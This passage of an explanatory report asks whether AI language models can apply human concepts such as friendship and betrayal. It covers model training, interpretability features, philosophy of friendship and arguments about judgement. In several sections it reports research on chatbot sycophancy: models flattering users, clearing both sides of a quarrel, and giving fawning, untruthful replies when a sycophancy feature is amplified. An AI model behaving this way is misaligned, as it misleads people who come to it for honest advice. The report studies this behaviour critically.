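# Can AI model friendship and other human concepts, and where is human judgement still needed?

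## Four questions about machines and human concepts

A language model is a computer system trained to predict text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people consult them about friends, partners and relatives as well as about code and tax. Words such as "friend", "loyal" and "betrayal" have no agreed definition, and two sensible people who know all the facts of a quarrel can still differ over whether one of these words fits. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all study how well machines handle such concepts and what people should leave to machines that handle them well.

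We will use an invented example throughout. Maya and Lena have been friends for twenty years. Lena missed the funeral of Maya's father and has sent only short messages since. Maya tells a chatbot what happened and asks whether she should end the friendship.

Real users send many requests of this kind. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, applied an automatic classifier to conversations from about 639,000 users in March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of the conversations, users asked what to do in their own lives, often in the form "Should I…?", and 12% of those conversations concerned relationships. That is some 4,500 conversations, though the examples Anthropic published are mostly about romance.

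Maya's request holds four questions, and they are easy to run together:

1. Can the system apply "friend" and "betrayal" as people do, sorting cases old and new the way competent users of the words would sort them?
2. Does it understand those concepts?
3. Could it be a friend to Maya?
4. Should its verdict settle what she does?

A system can apply a concept well without understanding it. A banknote-sorting machine can separate genuine notes from forgeries, including notes it has never processed before, but nobody thinks the machine understands money. Debt, wages and theft play no part in how it works. A chatbot is a much stronger candidate for understanding, because it can also compare cases, answer objections and produce reasons. People disagree about how much these abilities count towards understanding.

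Understanding someone doesn't make you their friend either. A family therapist might see what went wrong between Maya and Lena more clearly than either of them and still be a professional Maya pays. Maya's own impression is a poor guide to whether a machine understands her or is her friend, because people can feel understood and befriended by something that understands nothing. In the experiments behind *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most participants who had a choice picked a sycophantic chatbot (one that tends to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice) over more balanced ones. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, rather than for the quality of its advice.

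Being a friend doesn't give someone authority over the decision. Suppose Maya also asks Tom, who has known both women since school and is undoubtedly a friend, and he tells her to drop Lena. Maya can respect him and still ring Lena, and Tom would be badly out of line if he sent the farewell message himself. Using the word "betrayal" correctly doesn't give someone that authority either, since Maya could agree that Lena betrayed her and still forgive her.

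OpenAI has taken a public position on the last of the four questions. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company wrote that ChatGPT should not answer a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help the user think it through, an aim it called "guiding—not deciding". OpenAI did not argue for this rule at length, and two different arguments could support it. One is that chatbots judge such cases badly, in which case the rule should be dropped once they judge them well. The other is that the decision belongs to the person whose life it is, which would be a reason to keep the rule even if chatbots improved.

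### How a language model is made

A language model learns to use the word "friend" through training, without anyone writing a rule for it. Developers start with a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. The units are called neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight, and training adjusts these weights until the network's output improves.

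In the first stage, pre-training, the network learns to predict the next word. Given the line "She didn't even come to Dad's funeral, and I felt", it assigns a probability to every word that could follow (strictly, to every token, which may be a word or part of one). Suppose it gives "hurt" a probability of 0.3 and "betrayed" 0.2, and the writer's next word was "betrayed". The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the real word, here −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. If the network had given "betrayed" a probability of 0.8, the penalty would have been about 0.2. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty and moves on to the next example. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, a leading model goes through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on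 tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Training a model to predict text rewards it for learning a good deal about people. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, and that a character full of guilt makes different choices from one who feels vindicated. A model that tracks such differences will predict the next word better than one that does not.

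Networks calculate with numbers, so each word is represented by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which serves as its coordinates in a space. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. In a made-up example with only two, "friend" might be at (4, 3), "companion" at (3, 4) and "invoice" at (−3, 4). A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two points as seen from the origin. It equals the sum of the pairwise products of their coordinates, divided by the product of their distances from the origin. For "friend" and "companion" this gives (12 + 12) / 25, or 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. For "friend" and "invoice" it gives (−12 + 12) / 25, which is 0. Training sets the coordinates, and words that people use in similar contexts tend to end up near one another.

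A word has the same starting point wherever it occurs, so "friend" starts at the same point in "friend request" and "my oldest friend". The network's layers then shift that point according to the surrounding words. Most current models do this with a mechanism called attention, which computes how much each of the other words should count.

Whole passages can have embeddings too. For *Social Sycophancy* (2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues wanted personal questions with no clear right answer, so they filtered a mixed set of advice questions from earlier studies. They used a small embedding model to turn each question into a point, used software to group points that lay close together, and kept the groups they wanted, including romantic relationships, emotional fatigue and "social disconnections". This gave them 3,027 questions with human answers. The software could group questions about relationships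 without a definition of a relationship because people who write about relationships write alike. Closeness between embeddings can establish little more than that similarity.

Pre-training yields a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given Maya's message, it might add another paragraph of grievances in her voice. The second stage, post-training, trains the model to answer. Developers first train it on examples of the replies they want. People then score or compare its answers, and an algorithm changes the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. AI models now do some of this rating. To improve how Claude handles conversations about relationships, Anthropic had it write two replies to each of a set of invented scenarios, and a separate copy of Claude graded the replies against the company's written account of how Claude should behave.

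A model trained on people's ratings picks up their tastes as well as their knowledge. Cheng, Yu and colleagues examined collections of preferred and rejected answers that developers use for this training, and found that the preferences rewarded flattering and face-saving replies. So a warm answer to Maya is weak evidence about Lena, because it may mostly reflect what earlier raters liked to read.

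### Features that researchers can read and alter

A network turns input words into output words by computing a very large set of intermediate numbers, called activations. For a long time, researchers could see these numbers but couldn't interpret them. Looking at a single neuron helps little, because each concept involves many neurons, which also take part in many other concepts.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, got further by looking for combinations of neurons. They used dictionary learning, which picks out patterns of activation, called features, that recur across many contexts. They extracted millions of features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in public use. Some respond to a city or a chemical element in any language, and others to something as abstract as a conversation about keeping secrets. The team could also measure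 how close two features were by comparing the neurons involved. Anthropic reported in its summary of the work that features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances and the phrase "catch-22" were close to one for "inner conflict". A person listing things related to inner conflict might well include the same ones, and Maya's predicament would fit on that list.

A feature might accompany a topic without affecting what the model writes. To test this, researchers change the feature and watch the output. When the team amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in answers on almost any subject and, when asked about its physical form, answered that it was the bridge. Amplifying a feature for sycophantic praise produced fawning and untruthful replies to a boastful user. These features therefore help cause the model's output.

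Two years later, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did something similar for feelings in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which characters felt each of 171 emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", then fed the stories back in and recorded the activations typical of each emotion. In one check, they gave the model a message from a user who had taken some Tylenol, and varied only the dose. As the dose rose towards a lethal level, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker, although the text contained no word for fear. When a user wrote that everything was terrible, a "loving" pattern became active both before and during the model's reply.

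Anthropic says explicitly that these findings don't show whether the model feels anything. In the earlier work, the team also cautioned that the features it had extracted were a small part of what the model had learned, and that a list of features does not explain how the model uses them. Still, researchers can find something inside the model that corresponds to "fear" or "divided loyalty", predict when it will be active, and change the output by changing it. This makes it hard to dismiss a chatbot as just a store of sentences. Whether the model understands these concepts is a separate question.

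### What the chatbot has to go on

When Maya presses Enter, the system has her message and whatever the product has kept of her earlier conversations. Its weights also hold patterns from an enormous number of other people's accounts of funerals, silences, apologies and friendships that ended or lasted. This has some value, because none of Maya's human friends could draw on so many cases.

The chatbot does not have Lena's side. Lena may have been ill that week and ashamed to admit it, or she may believe that Maya became distant first. The chatbot also has only the parts of the twenty years that Maya thinks to mention, and she is choosing them while she is hurt. It could ask her for more, but it would still get only her version.

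*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested how much it matters that a chatbot hears only one side of a conflict. The researchers took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. In each, readers had cleared the narrator and blamed the other party. The researchers gave chatbots the original post and, separately, a version as the other party might tell it, and asked each time only for a verdict on the narrator. In the ordinary consumer apps, Gemini 3 Flash cleared both narrators in about 21% of the pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 38%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 43% and ChatGPT-5.3 in 45%. Clearing both disagreed with the forum's readers, although it is not always a contradiction, since in some quarrels nobody is at fault. The chatbots might also have hedged if they had been allowed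 to explain their verdicts. Even so, in a large share of cases Maya and Lena could each have asked the same product and been told they were in the right.

The results depended on the product as well as the model. When Klem and Peters reached the same DeepSeek model through the interface for programmers, it cleared both narrators in 82% of pairs, while the other three models did so less often there than in their apps. In one reply they print, DeepSeek told a user who disliked a best friend's closeness to an ex-boyfriend that the friend was breaking an unspoken code and that it was normal to feel "betrayed". Forum readers had judged the user to be in the wrong, so in their view DeepSeek applied the word to the wrong person, though it used it fluently and in a fitting tone.

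Part of the trouble may be that such replies leave out the other person's point of view. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot designed to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version mentioned the other person less often and said less about how that person might see the conflict. This analysis was exploratory, so it suggests a mechanism but doesn't prove one.

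Human advisers also hear one-sided stories. Tom, hearing Maya cry on the phone, may be no fairer to Lena than the chatbot is, but he remembers Lena at nineteen and can call her to ask for her side.

Maya, or anyone who answers for her, has to use judgement, which means deciding how a concept or value applies to a particular case when no rule settles it. No rule sets how many short messages after a missed funeral amount to betrayal, so someone has to decide whether these messages from this friend do.

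The report next discusses friendship itself. "Friend" and "betrayal" are thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once, and nobody can tell whether a machine applies them correctly without some idea of what correct use would be. The report then covers two philosophical disputes, over whether applying such concepts takes a kind of judgement that machines lack and whether a system that learns from text can mean anything by "friend". Next are experiments on how models represent abstract concepts and how well they recognise a relationship from behaviour, followed by arguments about whether such a system could be a friend. The report then turns to decisions: how well machines predict what a particular person would choose, what their advice is worth, why it can matter who makes a hard choice, and what human oversight adds when the decision affects somebody else.

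## What makes friendship hard to define

Philosophers have tried to define friendship since antiquity. Aristotle devoted two of the ten books of *The Nicomachean Ethics* to it, and early on he asks whether friendship is one kind of thing or several. Some people thought it was one kind because friendships differ in degree, with some closer than others. Aristotle thought this argument was weak, since things of different kinds can also differ in degree.

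### Aristotle's three kinds

Aristotle says that friends wish each other well, and that each knows the other does. He sorts friendships into three kinds by what the friends love each other for. In a friendship of utility, they love each other for some benefit, as when two parents get on because they take turns driving the children to school. In a friendship of pleasure, they love each other for the enjoyment, as when two people make each other laugh. In a friendship of character, which translators also call complete friendship, each loves the other for being a good person.

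Aristotle sees nothing strange in people parting when they were friends for usefulness or fun and that runs out. Friendships based on character last longer because character changes more slowly. They are also rare and slow to form, since people can't know each other well until they have "eaten salt together", in the words of a proverb he quotes. Aristotle counts only these people as friends in the full sense, and calls the others friends because their relationships resemble this kind.

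Aristotle also observes that most quarrels between friends arise when they are not friends in the way they think they are. This could be what went wrong between Maya and Lena. Maya may have believed for twenty years that Lena valued her for who she was, while Lena thought of her as good company. If so, they never had a friendship of character for Lena to betray.

Bennett Helm's *Friendship* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a difficulty with the two lesser kinds. Friends are supposed to care about each other for the other's sake, and a parent who wishes the other well only because of the lifts hardly seems to be a friend. Most recent philosophers therefore set utility and pleasure friendships aside as deficient. Helm's *Notes to Friendship* quotes a more generous reading by John Cooper, who takes Aristotle's "because" to give the cause of the goodwill rather than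 its purpose. On this reading, the parents' affection can be real even if the lifts started it. The strict reading excludes a large share of the people anyone calls a friend, many of whom Cooper's reading keeps.

### Three features and four hard cases

Helm finds three themes in modern accounts of friendship: mutual caring, intimacy and shared activity. Caring about a friend means feeling joy or disappointment at what happens to her, and acting for her good without an ulterior motive.

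Philosophers disagree about what makes a friendship intimate. Laurence Thomas thinks it is telling each other things you would tell hardly anyone else. Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett mock this as "the secrets view". In their account, close friends let each other shape their interests and how they see themselves. For example, someone with no interest in opera might go because her friend loves it, and come to love it too.

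Shared activity counts towards friendship only if the friends do it partly for the sake of doing it together. Helping a neighbour with his fence only so that he will help paint your house doesn't count.

A feature is necessary for friendship if every friendship has it, so one clear friendship without it would show that it isn't necessary. A definition can also be too loose and include people who aren't friends. Four cases raise doubts about whether the three features are all necessary and whether together they exclude everyone who isn't a friend.

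In Shakespeare's *Othello*, the general Othello trusts his ensign Iago, who is plotting to ruin him and persuades him that his wife is unfaithful. The two men spend a lot of time together, and Othello tells Iago his worst fears. He is also very receptive in Cocking and Kennett's sense, since he lets Iago reshape his view of his marriage and of himself. Yet they were never friends, even before Othello learned the truth, because Iago never wished him well. Aristotle thought that the victim of a pretended friendship has more reason to complain than the victim of a coin forger, because friendship is worth more than money.

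Friendship requires caring on both sides. A fan may know a singer's life story and grieve when she falls ill, but they are not friends if the singer doesn't know the fan exists. Aristotle noticed that people watching a contest can feel goodwill towards a competitor they have never met, but he did not call this friendship. Helm likewise writes that love can go unreturned, but "unrequited friendship is senseless". This requirement matters for whether a chatbot could be anyone's friend.

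Suppose two women shared a flat as students and haven't spoken for ten years, but either would drive over to help if the other rang tonight in trouble. Many people would call them friends, and if that's right, regular contact isn't necessary for friendship. Aristotle supports both sides. He writes that distance interrupts the activity of friendship without ending the friendship, and he compares separated friends to friends who are asleep. But he adds that a long absence seems to make people forget, and that people who approve of each other without spending their lives together have goodwill rather than friendship. Helm's version of the condition is weaker and rules out only people who never do anything together. It doesn't exclude the two women, but it also doesn't settle when a lapsed friendship is over.

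Colleagues who meet every day do a lot together. But as the psychologist Blaine Fowers (2025) points out, time together doesn't automatically produce a strong friendship, because both people have to want that time and spend it for the friendship's sake. A fair check is whether they would still meet if one of them changed jobs. Colleagues can also care about each other, but Helm says they lack the intimacy that friends have. It is less clear how much intimacy friendship requires. People readily call someone a friend when they meet only for lunch twice a week. Nancy Sherman's reading of Aristotle, in which friends work out together how best to live, would exclude that pair and nearly everyone else, though Helm explains that she offers it as an ideal.

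Simple definitions built from these features all go wrong somewhere:

| Friends are people who… | Lets in wrongly | Keeps out wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| feel goodwill, on at least one side | The fan and the idol; Othello and Iago | No clear case |
| confide in each other | Strangers in a support group | Old friends who never discuss their feelings |
| regularly do things together | Othello and Iago; colleagues with nothing else in common | The women who haven't spoken for ten years |
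| care about each other, and know it | Colleagues who are fond of each other but not close | No clear case |
| love each other for their good character | No clear case | Most ordinary friends |

Of the three, mutual caring is the best candidate for a necessary condition, though it isn't sufficient. It is also the hardest to observe. Iago seems to Othello to be a friend for most of the play, and Lena's short messages could come from indifference as easily as from shame. A person or machine judging a friendship from outside has to infer caring from signs that can mislead.

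### Thick concepts and contested concepts

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts such as courage, brutality and treachery "thick". Whether an act was treachery depends on the facts, since the victim must have trusted the traitor, but calling it treachery also condemns it. A thin concept such as "wrong" evaluates an act but describes almost nothing about it. Some philosophers go further and claim that the cases a thick concept covers share no pattern that can be stated in neutral words. They call this shapelessness, and the next section discusses it.

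"Friend" is harder to classify than "loyal" or "betrayal", which are clearly thick terms. "She was a real friend to me" is praise, but a police report can list a suspect's friends without praising anybody, and "bad friend" makes sense in a way that "cowardly courage" does not. Still, the word carries expectations. If Lena was Maya's friend, she had a reason to come to the funeral that a stranger didn't have.

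People can also argue about such expectations indefinitely. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that people can dispute a word endlessly without being confused or acting in bad faith. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and "a Christian life". To illustrate, he invented a game similar to skittles with no points or judges, in which the champions are whoever plays best. One team specialises in speed, another in direction, another in swerve. Each team's supporters call it the true champions and can point to real merits in its play, but no general principle settles whether speed counts for more than direction.

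Gallie set seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. The concept credits someone with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders of importance.
4. The achievement is "open", meaning that changing circumstances can modify it in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and defends its own use against theirs.
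6. All sides trace their use back to an exemplar, such as a tradition, whose authority they accept.
7. The competition between them plausibly helps to sustain or develop the achievement.

The last two answer the objection that the teams may be playing different games under the same word. Gallie replied that they are playing the same game if they all learned it from the same model and differ over what was best in it.

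Friendship meets the first four conditions fairly well, at least when people speak of a *good* or *true* friend. Philosophers rank caring, confiding and doing things together differently, and Aristotle could not have foreseen friendships carried on mainly by text message. It meets the fifth only some of the time. Someone who introduces "my friend Tom" at a party isn't defending one use of the word against another, but Maya and Lena would be if they argued about the funeral.

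The sixth condition fits friendship worst. There are celebrated friendships, such as David and Jonathan's in the Bible, but people can argue about friendship without accepting any of them as a model. But Gallie admitted that none of his own examples met the conditions precisely, and for art he allowed several traditions in place of a single exemplar. The seventh condition fits only partly, because arguing about what friends owe each other may make people better friends but also ends friendships. Gallie accepted that rivalry over a concept could wreck the activity it was supposed to help. "True friend" therefore comes close to being essentially contested, while "friend" on its own mostly doesn't.

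The objection that people are talking about different things is also harder to dismiss for friendship. Helm remarks that philosophers' accounts of intimacy differ so much that they may not all describe the same thing. Some seem to describe acquaintances and others the closest of friends. Such a dispute ends once each side says which relationship it means, but Maya and Lena would still disagree, because they both mean close friendship.

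### Vague, context-dependent or contested

Neighbours who have had dinner together four times are a borderline case of friends. The word is vague, which means that it has no sharp boundary, and more facts about the dinners wouldn't supply one. A researcher who needed a cut-off could require five dinners, and nobody would have much reason to object. (Gallie also calls contested concepts "persistently vague", but he means that one proper use is no sure guide to the next.)

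Context-dependence is a different problem, in which who counts as a friend depends on the situation. When someone asks Maya who she had lunch with, she says "a friend", meaning a woman from the office. When she has to name a friend on a hospital form as an emergency contact, she doesn't think of that woman. Maya hasn't contradicted herself, because a friend has to meet a different standard in each case. The apparent contradiction disappears once it's clear which standard applies.

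Finally, the concept of friendship can be contested. Suppose Tom learns that Maya's partner is having an affair. Two people agree on the facts and the context, but one thinks a true friend would tell her and the other thinks a true friend would stay out of it. A rule that friends always tell wouldn't settle their disagreement, because it would take the first person's side.

A test of whether a machine understands the word "friend" should score these cases differently. Either answer about the neighbours is acceptable, but listing the lunch companion as the emergency contact would be a mistake. Presenting one view of Tom's duty as the definition of friendship would also be a mistake. Even if many people share that view, competent users of the word know that there are others.

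### A map of 159 relationships

The anthropologist Alan Fiske proposed in 1992 that people organise their social lives with four basic models. In communal sharing, people share what they have without keeping track of who gave what. In authority ranking, some lead and others defer. In equality matching, people take turns or return like for like. In market pricing, they exchange things at a rate, as with wages or rent. The same two friends can use several of these models, so none of the four defines friendship. Maya and Lena, for example, might share their food on holiday, take turns hosting dinner, and agree on a fair price when one sells the other her old car.

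In *The conceptual structure of human relationships across modern and historical cultures*, Cheng, Popal and colleagues (2025) combined Fiske's theory with 14 others. They drew 30 features, such as intimacy, equality and the exchange of money, from these theories. They also compiled a list of 159 relationships with help from language-processing software. They recruited 1,065 Americans online to rate the relationships with a slider, for example from "passive" to "active". Each person rated only a few relationships on some of the features, and the researchers averaged the answers.

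Many such ratings overlap, since a relationship that people rate as intimate will usually get a high rating for expressing love as well. Principal component analysis uses this overlap to replace many ratings with a few dimensions. A relationship's score on one dimension is a weighted sum of its ratings, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₃₀r₃₀, and the method looks for weights that preserve as much of the variation between relationships as possible. Five dimensions preserved about 82% of it:

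- **Formality** separates officer and soldier from parent and infant.
- **Activeness** separates close relationships, such as husband and wife, from distant ones, such as strangers.
- **Valence** runs from hostile to friendly.
- **Exchange** separates relationships in which people trade money, goods or services from those in which they exchange intangible things, such as love or information.
- **Equality** separates pen friends from politician and supporter.

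When the researchers grouped the relationships by their ratings, they got three broad categories: hostile, public and private. "Close friends" fell into the private category, along with siblings. In a laboratory, another 60 people arranged the relationships on a screen by similarity and sorted them into groups of their own choosing. In these tasks, the private category split into family, romance and an "affiliative" type that covers friendship.

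The team then surveyed 17,686 people in 19 regions, in ten languages, and found the same five dimensions and three categories. They found the same pattern among 229 Mosuo, a farming people in south-west China who pass family names and property down the mother's line. Yin Wang, who supervised the study, recalls in *Mapping Human Relationships* that some questions puzzled the Mosuo because they involved relationships that did not exist in their society. The team used a list of 75 relationships that did exist there.

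People in different regions agreed most about family and romantic relationships. Casual acquaintances, neighbours and church members were among the relationships they disagreed about most. In China, for instance, people placed neighbours among informal, personal relationships, while Americans placed them closer to formal ones. The line between a friend and an acquaintance may therefore vary by country, even if people organise relationships in broadly the same way.

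Cheng, Popal and colleagues also argue that the pattern has lasted for 3,000 years, but the evidence for this is weaker. They used a language model trained on historical Chinese texts in place of people from the past. They gave it descriptions of each relationship that GPT-4 had drafted and scholars had refined, so the result may partly reflect modern ideas. They call the universality of their model "far from conclusive", partly because they relied mostly on online participants.

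The map is good for comparing kinds of relationship. If a machine placed close friends next to a dealer and a buyer, comparing its map with the human ratings would reveal the error. But the ratings can't show whether two particular people are friends, because the researchers told participants to set aside their own experiences and rate the common understanding of each relationship. For example, the list includes officer and soldier, friends, and enemies, but the ratings can't determine which of these fits Othello and Iago.

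The map also leaves out what two people have been through together, so Maya and Lena occupy the same point on it as every other pair of close friends. When philosophers ask why Maya couldn't just "trade up" to a kinder friend, they usually appeal to this shared history, although Helm doubts that anyone has explained how history justifies staying friends.

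## Whether applying value-laden concepts takes a judgement machines lack

Knowing where close friends sit on a map of relationships isn't enough to decide whether Lena betrayed Maya. That takes judgement, which philosophers have often treated as special. Two of their arguments, if they work, would show that machines can't exercise it. One starts from the failure of rules to settle such questions, and the other from the idea that people can use a word like "loyal" properly only if they care about what it is for.

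### The argument from rules

1. No set of rules fixes what loyalty or kindness requires in every case.
2. Machines only follow rules.
3. Therefore machines cannot judge what loyalty or kindness requires.

The opening premise goes back to Aristotle. He thought that general statements about how to act hold only for the most part, so a good person also needs practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to act on it for good ends. He compared a flexible decision to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone. He also noticed that young people can excel at geometry but lack practical wisdom because they haven't experienced enough particular situations.

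McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, used the example of kindness to make this point. Suppose kindness is proper attention to other people's feelings. Sometimes a decision will upset one person, but what matters is that somebody else has a right to it. A kind person has to notice this, so a rule about feelings isn't enough. McDowell thought that applying any code of conduct mechanically, however subtle the code, would likewise eventually seem wrong in some case, even to people who hadn't changed their minds.

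A rule for Maya might be that loyal friends come to the funeral of a friend's parent. Illness excuses a friend from going, but a mild cold doesn't, unless Maya's mother is frail and might catch it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* entry observes that exceptions to principles are common and exceptions to the exceptions are not unusual.

A long enough rule might cover every case. Most philosophers accept that values *supervene* on facts, which means that two situations can't differ in value unless they also differ in some factual detail. *Virtues and rules* concludes that even particularists, who deny that moral judgement depends on principles, must accept very fine-grained rules. In the extreme case, the rule would be a list of every possible situation with its verdict. Nobody could write or consult that list, so this doesn't refute the premise if it concerns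 rules that people could state and use.

Adding rules for applying the rules doesn't help, for a reason Kant gave in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). To use the rule about funerals, Maya has to recognise that it covers her case. If she needs a second rule for that, she has to recognise that the second rule applies too, and so on without end. At some point she must just see that the case fits. Kant called this ability judgement and considered it a talent that can be practised but not taught. He wrote that a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still blunder in applying them.

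Kant's regress argument is convincing, but it applies to every use of every rule. It shows that anyone who applies concepts must have some ability besides knowing rules. It gives no reason to think that only humans have that ability.

### Dreyfus and the hand-written machine

The premise that machines only follow rules seemed most plausible in the 1960s and 1970s, when many AI researchers wrote out facts and rules by hand. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised this approach in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), partly with the regress. To handle a missed funeral, such a program would need a rule about funerals and then more rules to identify the other relevant facts. An airline strike would be relevant, but the colour of Lena's car wouldn't be unless Maya's brother recognised the car outside a restaurant that afternoon. A programmer can't list in advance everything that might become relevant,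 and in Dreyfus's view people don't work from such a list either. A learner driver may change gear at the speed her instructor taught her, but an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the car.

In one sense, a computer stops the regress, because its circuits carry out an instruction such as "if this number is above 5, go to step 9" without having to interpret it. But Lena's silence first has to be turned into a number. With hand-written systems, a person did this, and with it much of the judging, before the machine started.

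Dreyfus's criticism fits those systems well but fits learned models badly, because nobody writes a rule about funerals for them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Delphi experiment, in which Jiang and colleagues trained a model on 1.75 million human moral judgements, mostly from educated Americans. Delphi coped better with small changes of context than the models in an earlier study, and many people found its responses to dilemmas intuitive. Some developers do use written principles in training, as Anthropic does when one copy of Claude grades another's replies. But those principles are in ordinary English, and the model still has to work out how they apply to each reply.

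A defender of the argument could point out that Delphi still follows rules, in the sense that a computer multiplies and adds exactly as its program dictates. But that is a different sense of "rule" from the one in the argument. In 1950 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behaviour, such as the laws of nature that apply to a human body. People have no complete set of rules of conduct, but they may still be subject to laws of behaviour. Maya's neurons obey the laws of chemistry, but this doesn't show that Maya can't judge.

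The argument therefore fails, because its first premise is about rules for being loyal, while its second is true of learned models only if it is about rules for doing arithmetic.

### What a finite set of examples leaves open

Replacing rules with examples raises its own problem, which McDowell illustrated with a case borrowed from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to "add 2" and correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000. Then he continues with 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is going on as before. His answers up to 1000 fitted both the teacher's understanding of the instruction and his own.

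Suppose ten yes-or-no facts are enough to describe any missed funeral, such as whether the friend was ill or whether she sent flowers. That gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible cases. Each case either is a betrayal or isn't, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways of sorting them, a number with 309 digits. If a learner is given the right answers for 100 cases, 2⁹²⁴ of those ways still fit all the answers. Any case the learner hasn't seen is a betrayal in exactly half of them. The examples alone are therefore no help with new cases, and the learner must already favour some ways of sorting over others.

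The philosopher Stanley Cavell, whom McDowell quotes, thought that nothing guarantees we will carry a word into new contexts in the same way. We mostly do, he wrote, because we share a sense "of what is similar to what else, what a rebuke, what forgiveness". In 1988, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart turned this into a challenge to neural networks. They granted that a network can generalise, but argued that it will group cases as people do only if it shares our sense of similarity. They suspected that sharing it would take human-like needs and emotions, and perhaps a human-like body.

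A network that learned only from 100 funerals would have great difficulty with Maya's case. A language model has trained on an enormous amount of human writing, in which people have already grouped things in their own way, so it may pick up much of their sense of similarity. It is hard to tell how much from the model's past answers, because any record of them is finite. McDowell didn't think we should fear that other people will suddenly write 1004. He thought our confidence in one another comes from a shared way of life and needs no hidden mechanism to support it. Confidence in a model needs some other support, such as tests or evidence about its internal workings.

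### The argument from shared concern

The Dreyfus brothers' doubt is close to a second argument against machines, which doesn't mention rules:

1. Thick concepts are shapeless: the things they cover share no pattern that anyone could state without evaluative words.
2. So only someone who shares the concern behind a thick concept can extend it to new cases.
3. A language model shares no such concern.
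4. Therefore it will go wrong on new cases.

The first two steps draw on McDowell's *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), though he wasn't writing about computers. He was arguing against philosophers such as R. M. Hare, who thought that words like "courageous" combine a neutral description with an attitude. McDowell argued that if Hare was right, an outsider could learn where "courageous" applies from the description alone, without even trying to understand why people admire courage.

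Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations* defends McDowell with an example in which the neutral description of courage is "strength and determination in the face of conflict". A man who slaps crying babies to quiet them so he can read fits this description, but nobody would call him courageous. Adding that the determination must be appropriate would exclude him, but "appropriate" is an evaluative word.

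Tact causes the same difficulty. *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts, 2011) gives examples in which it can be tactful to leave a conversation without drawing attention to oneself, or to stay and draw attention to oneself. Interrupting someone is usually impolite, but it is tactful if it saves the speaker from a blunder. Tact is shapeless in the sense that tactful acts as a group needn't have any factual detail in common. This is consistent with supervenience, which means here that two acts can't differ in tact without differing in some factual detail.

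Examples like these make shapelessness plausible but don't prove it. Roberts points out that McDowell never claimed to have proved it, and adds that nobody has a conclusive argument for the opposite view either.

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), by Jackson, Pettit and Smith, argues that a learnable concept must have a pattern, even if nobody can put it into words. The paper starts with how facts change moral verdicts. If we learn that someone broke a promise, we think she acted wrongly. We change our minds on learning that she did it to save a life, and change them back on learning that many more people died as a result. People also learn moral words from a finite number of cases and then apply them to new ones. If the cases had nothing factual in common, the three philosophers argue, learners would have nothing to pick up and extend to new cases.

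On his position, McDowell could reply that the cases do have something in common, but it is evaluative, as tactful acts have in common that they are tactful. In *Virtue and Reason*, he describes teaching as changing which similarities a pupil notices, through a few examples and some explanation of why each act was the thing to do. He thought it harder to explain how a pupil could guess, from so little teaching, a formula that the teachers themselves can't state. In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu also finds no compelling argument against shapelessness in what Jackson and his colleagues say.

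The learnability argument shows that there must be some pattern for learners to pick up, but not that the pattern can be usefully described in neutral terms. Light and sound reach Maya's senses, and her brain somehow gets from them to "betrayal", so some process connects the physical facts to the verdict. But the only way to describe that process might be to describe human brains and what they respond to. Such a pattern would be real, and a machine might be able to copy it, but it would not be a neutral definition of betrayal.

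Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* entry summarises, offer a compromise. They suggest that "just" means roughly "good because of certain features that distributions have", without naming the features. A neutral pattern could then exist even though the word's meaning doesn't reveal it. Roberts notes that on such a view an outsider could find the pattern without making evaluations, but is very unlikely to. That possibility could matter a great deal for a system that trains on millions of uses of a word, though it hardly matters for a human visitor who sees a few hundred.

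### The sympathetic outsider

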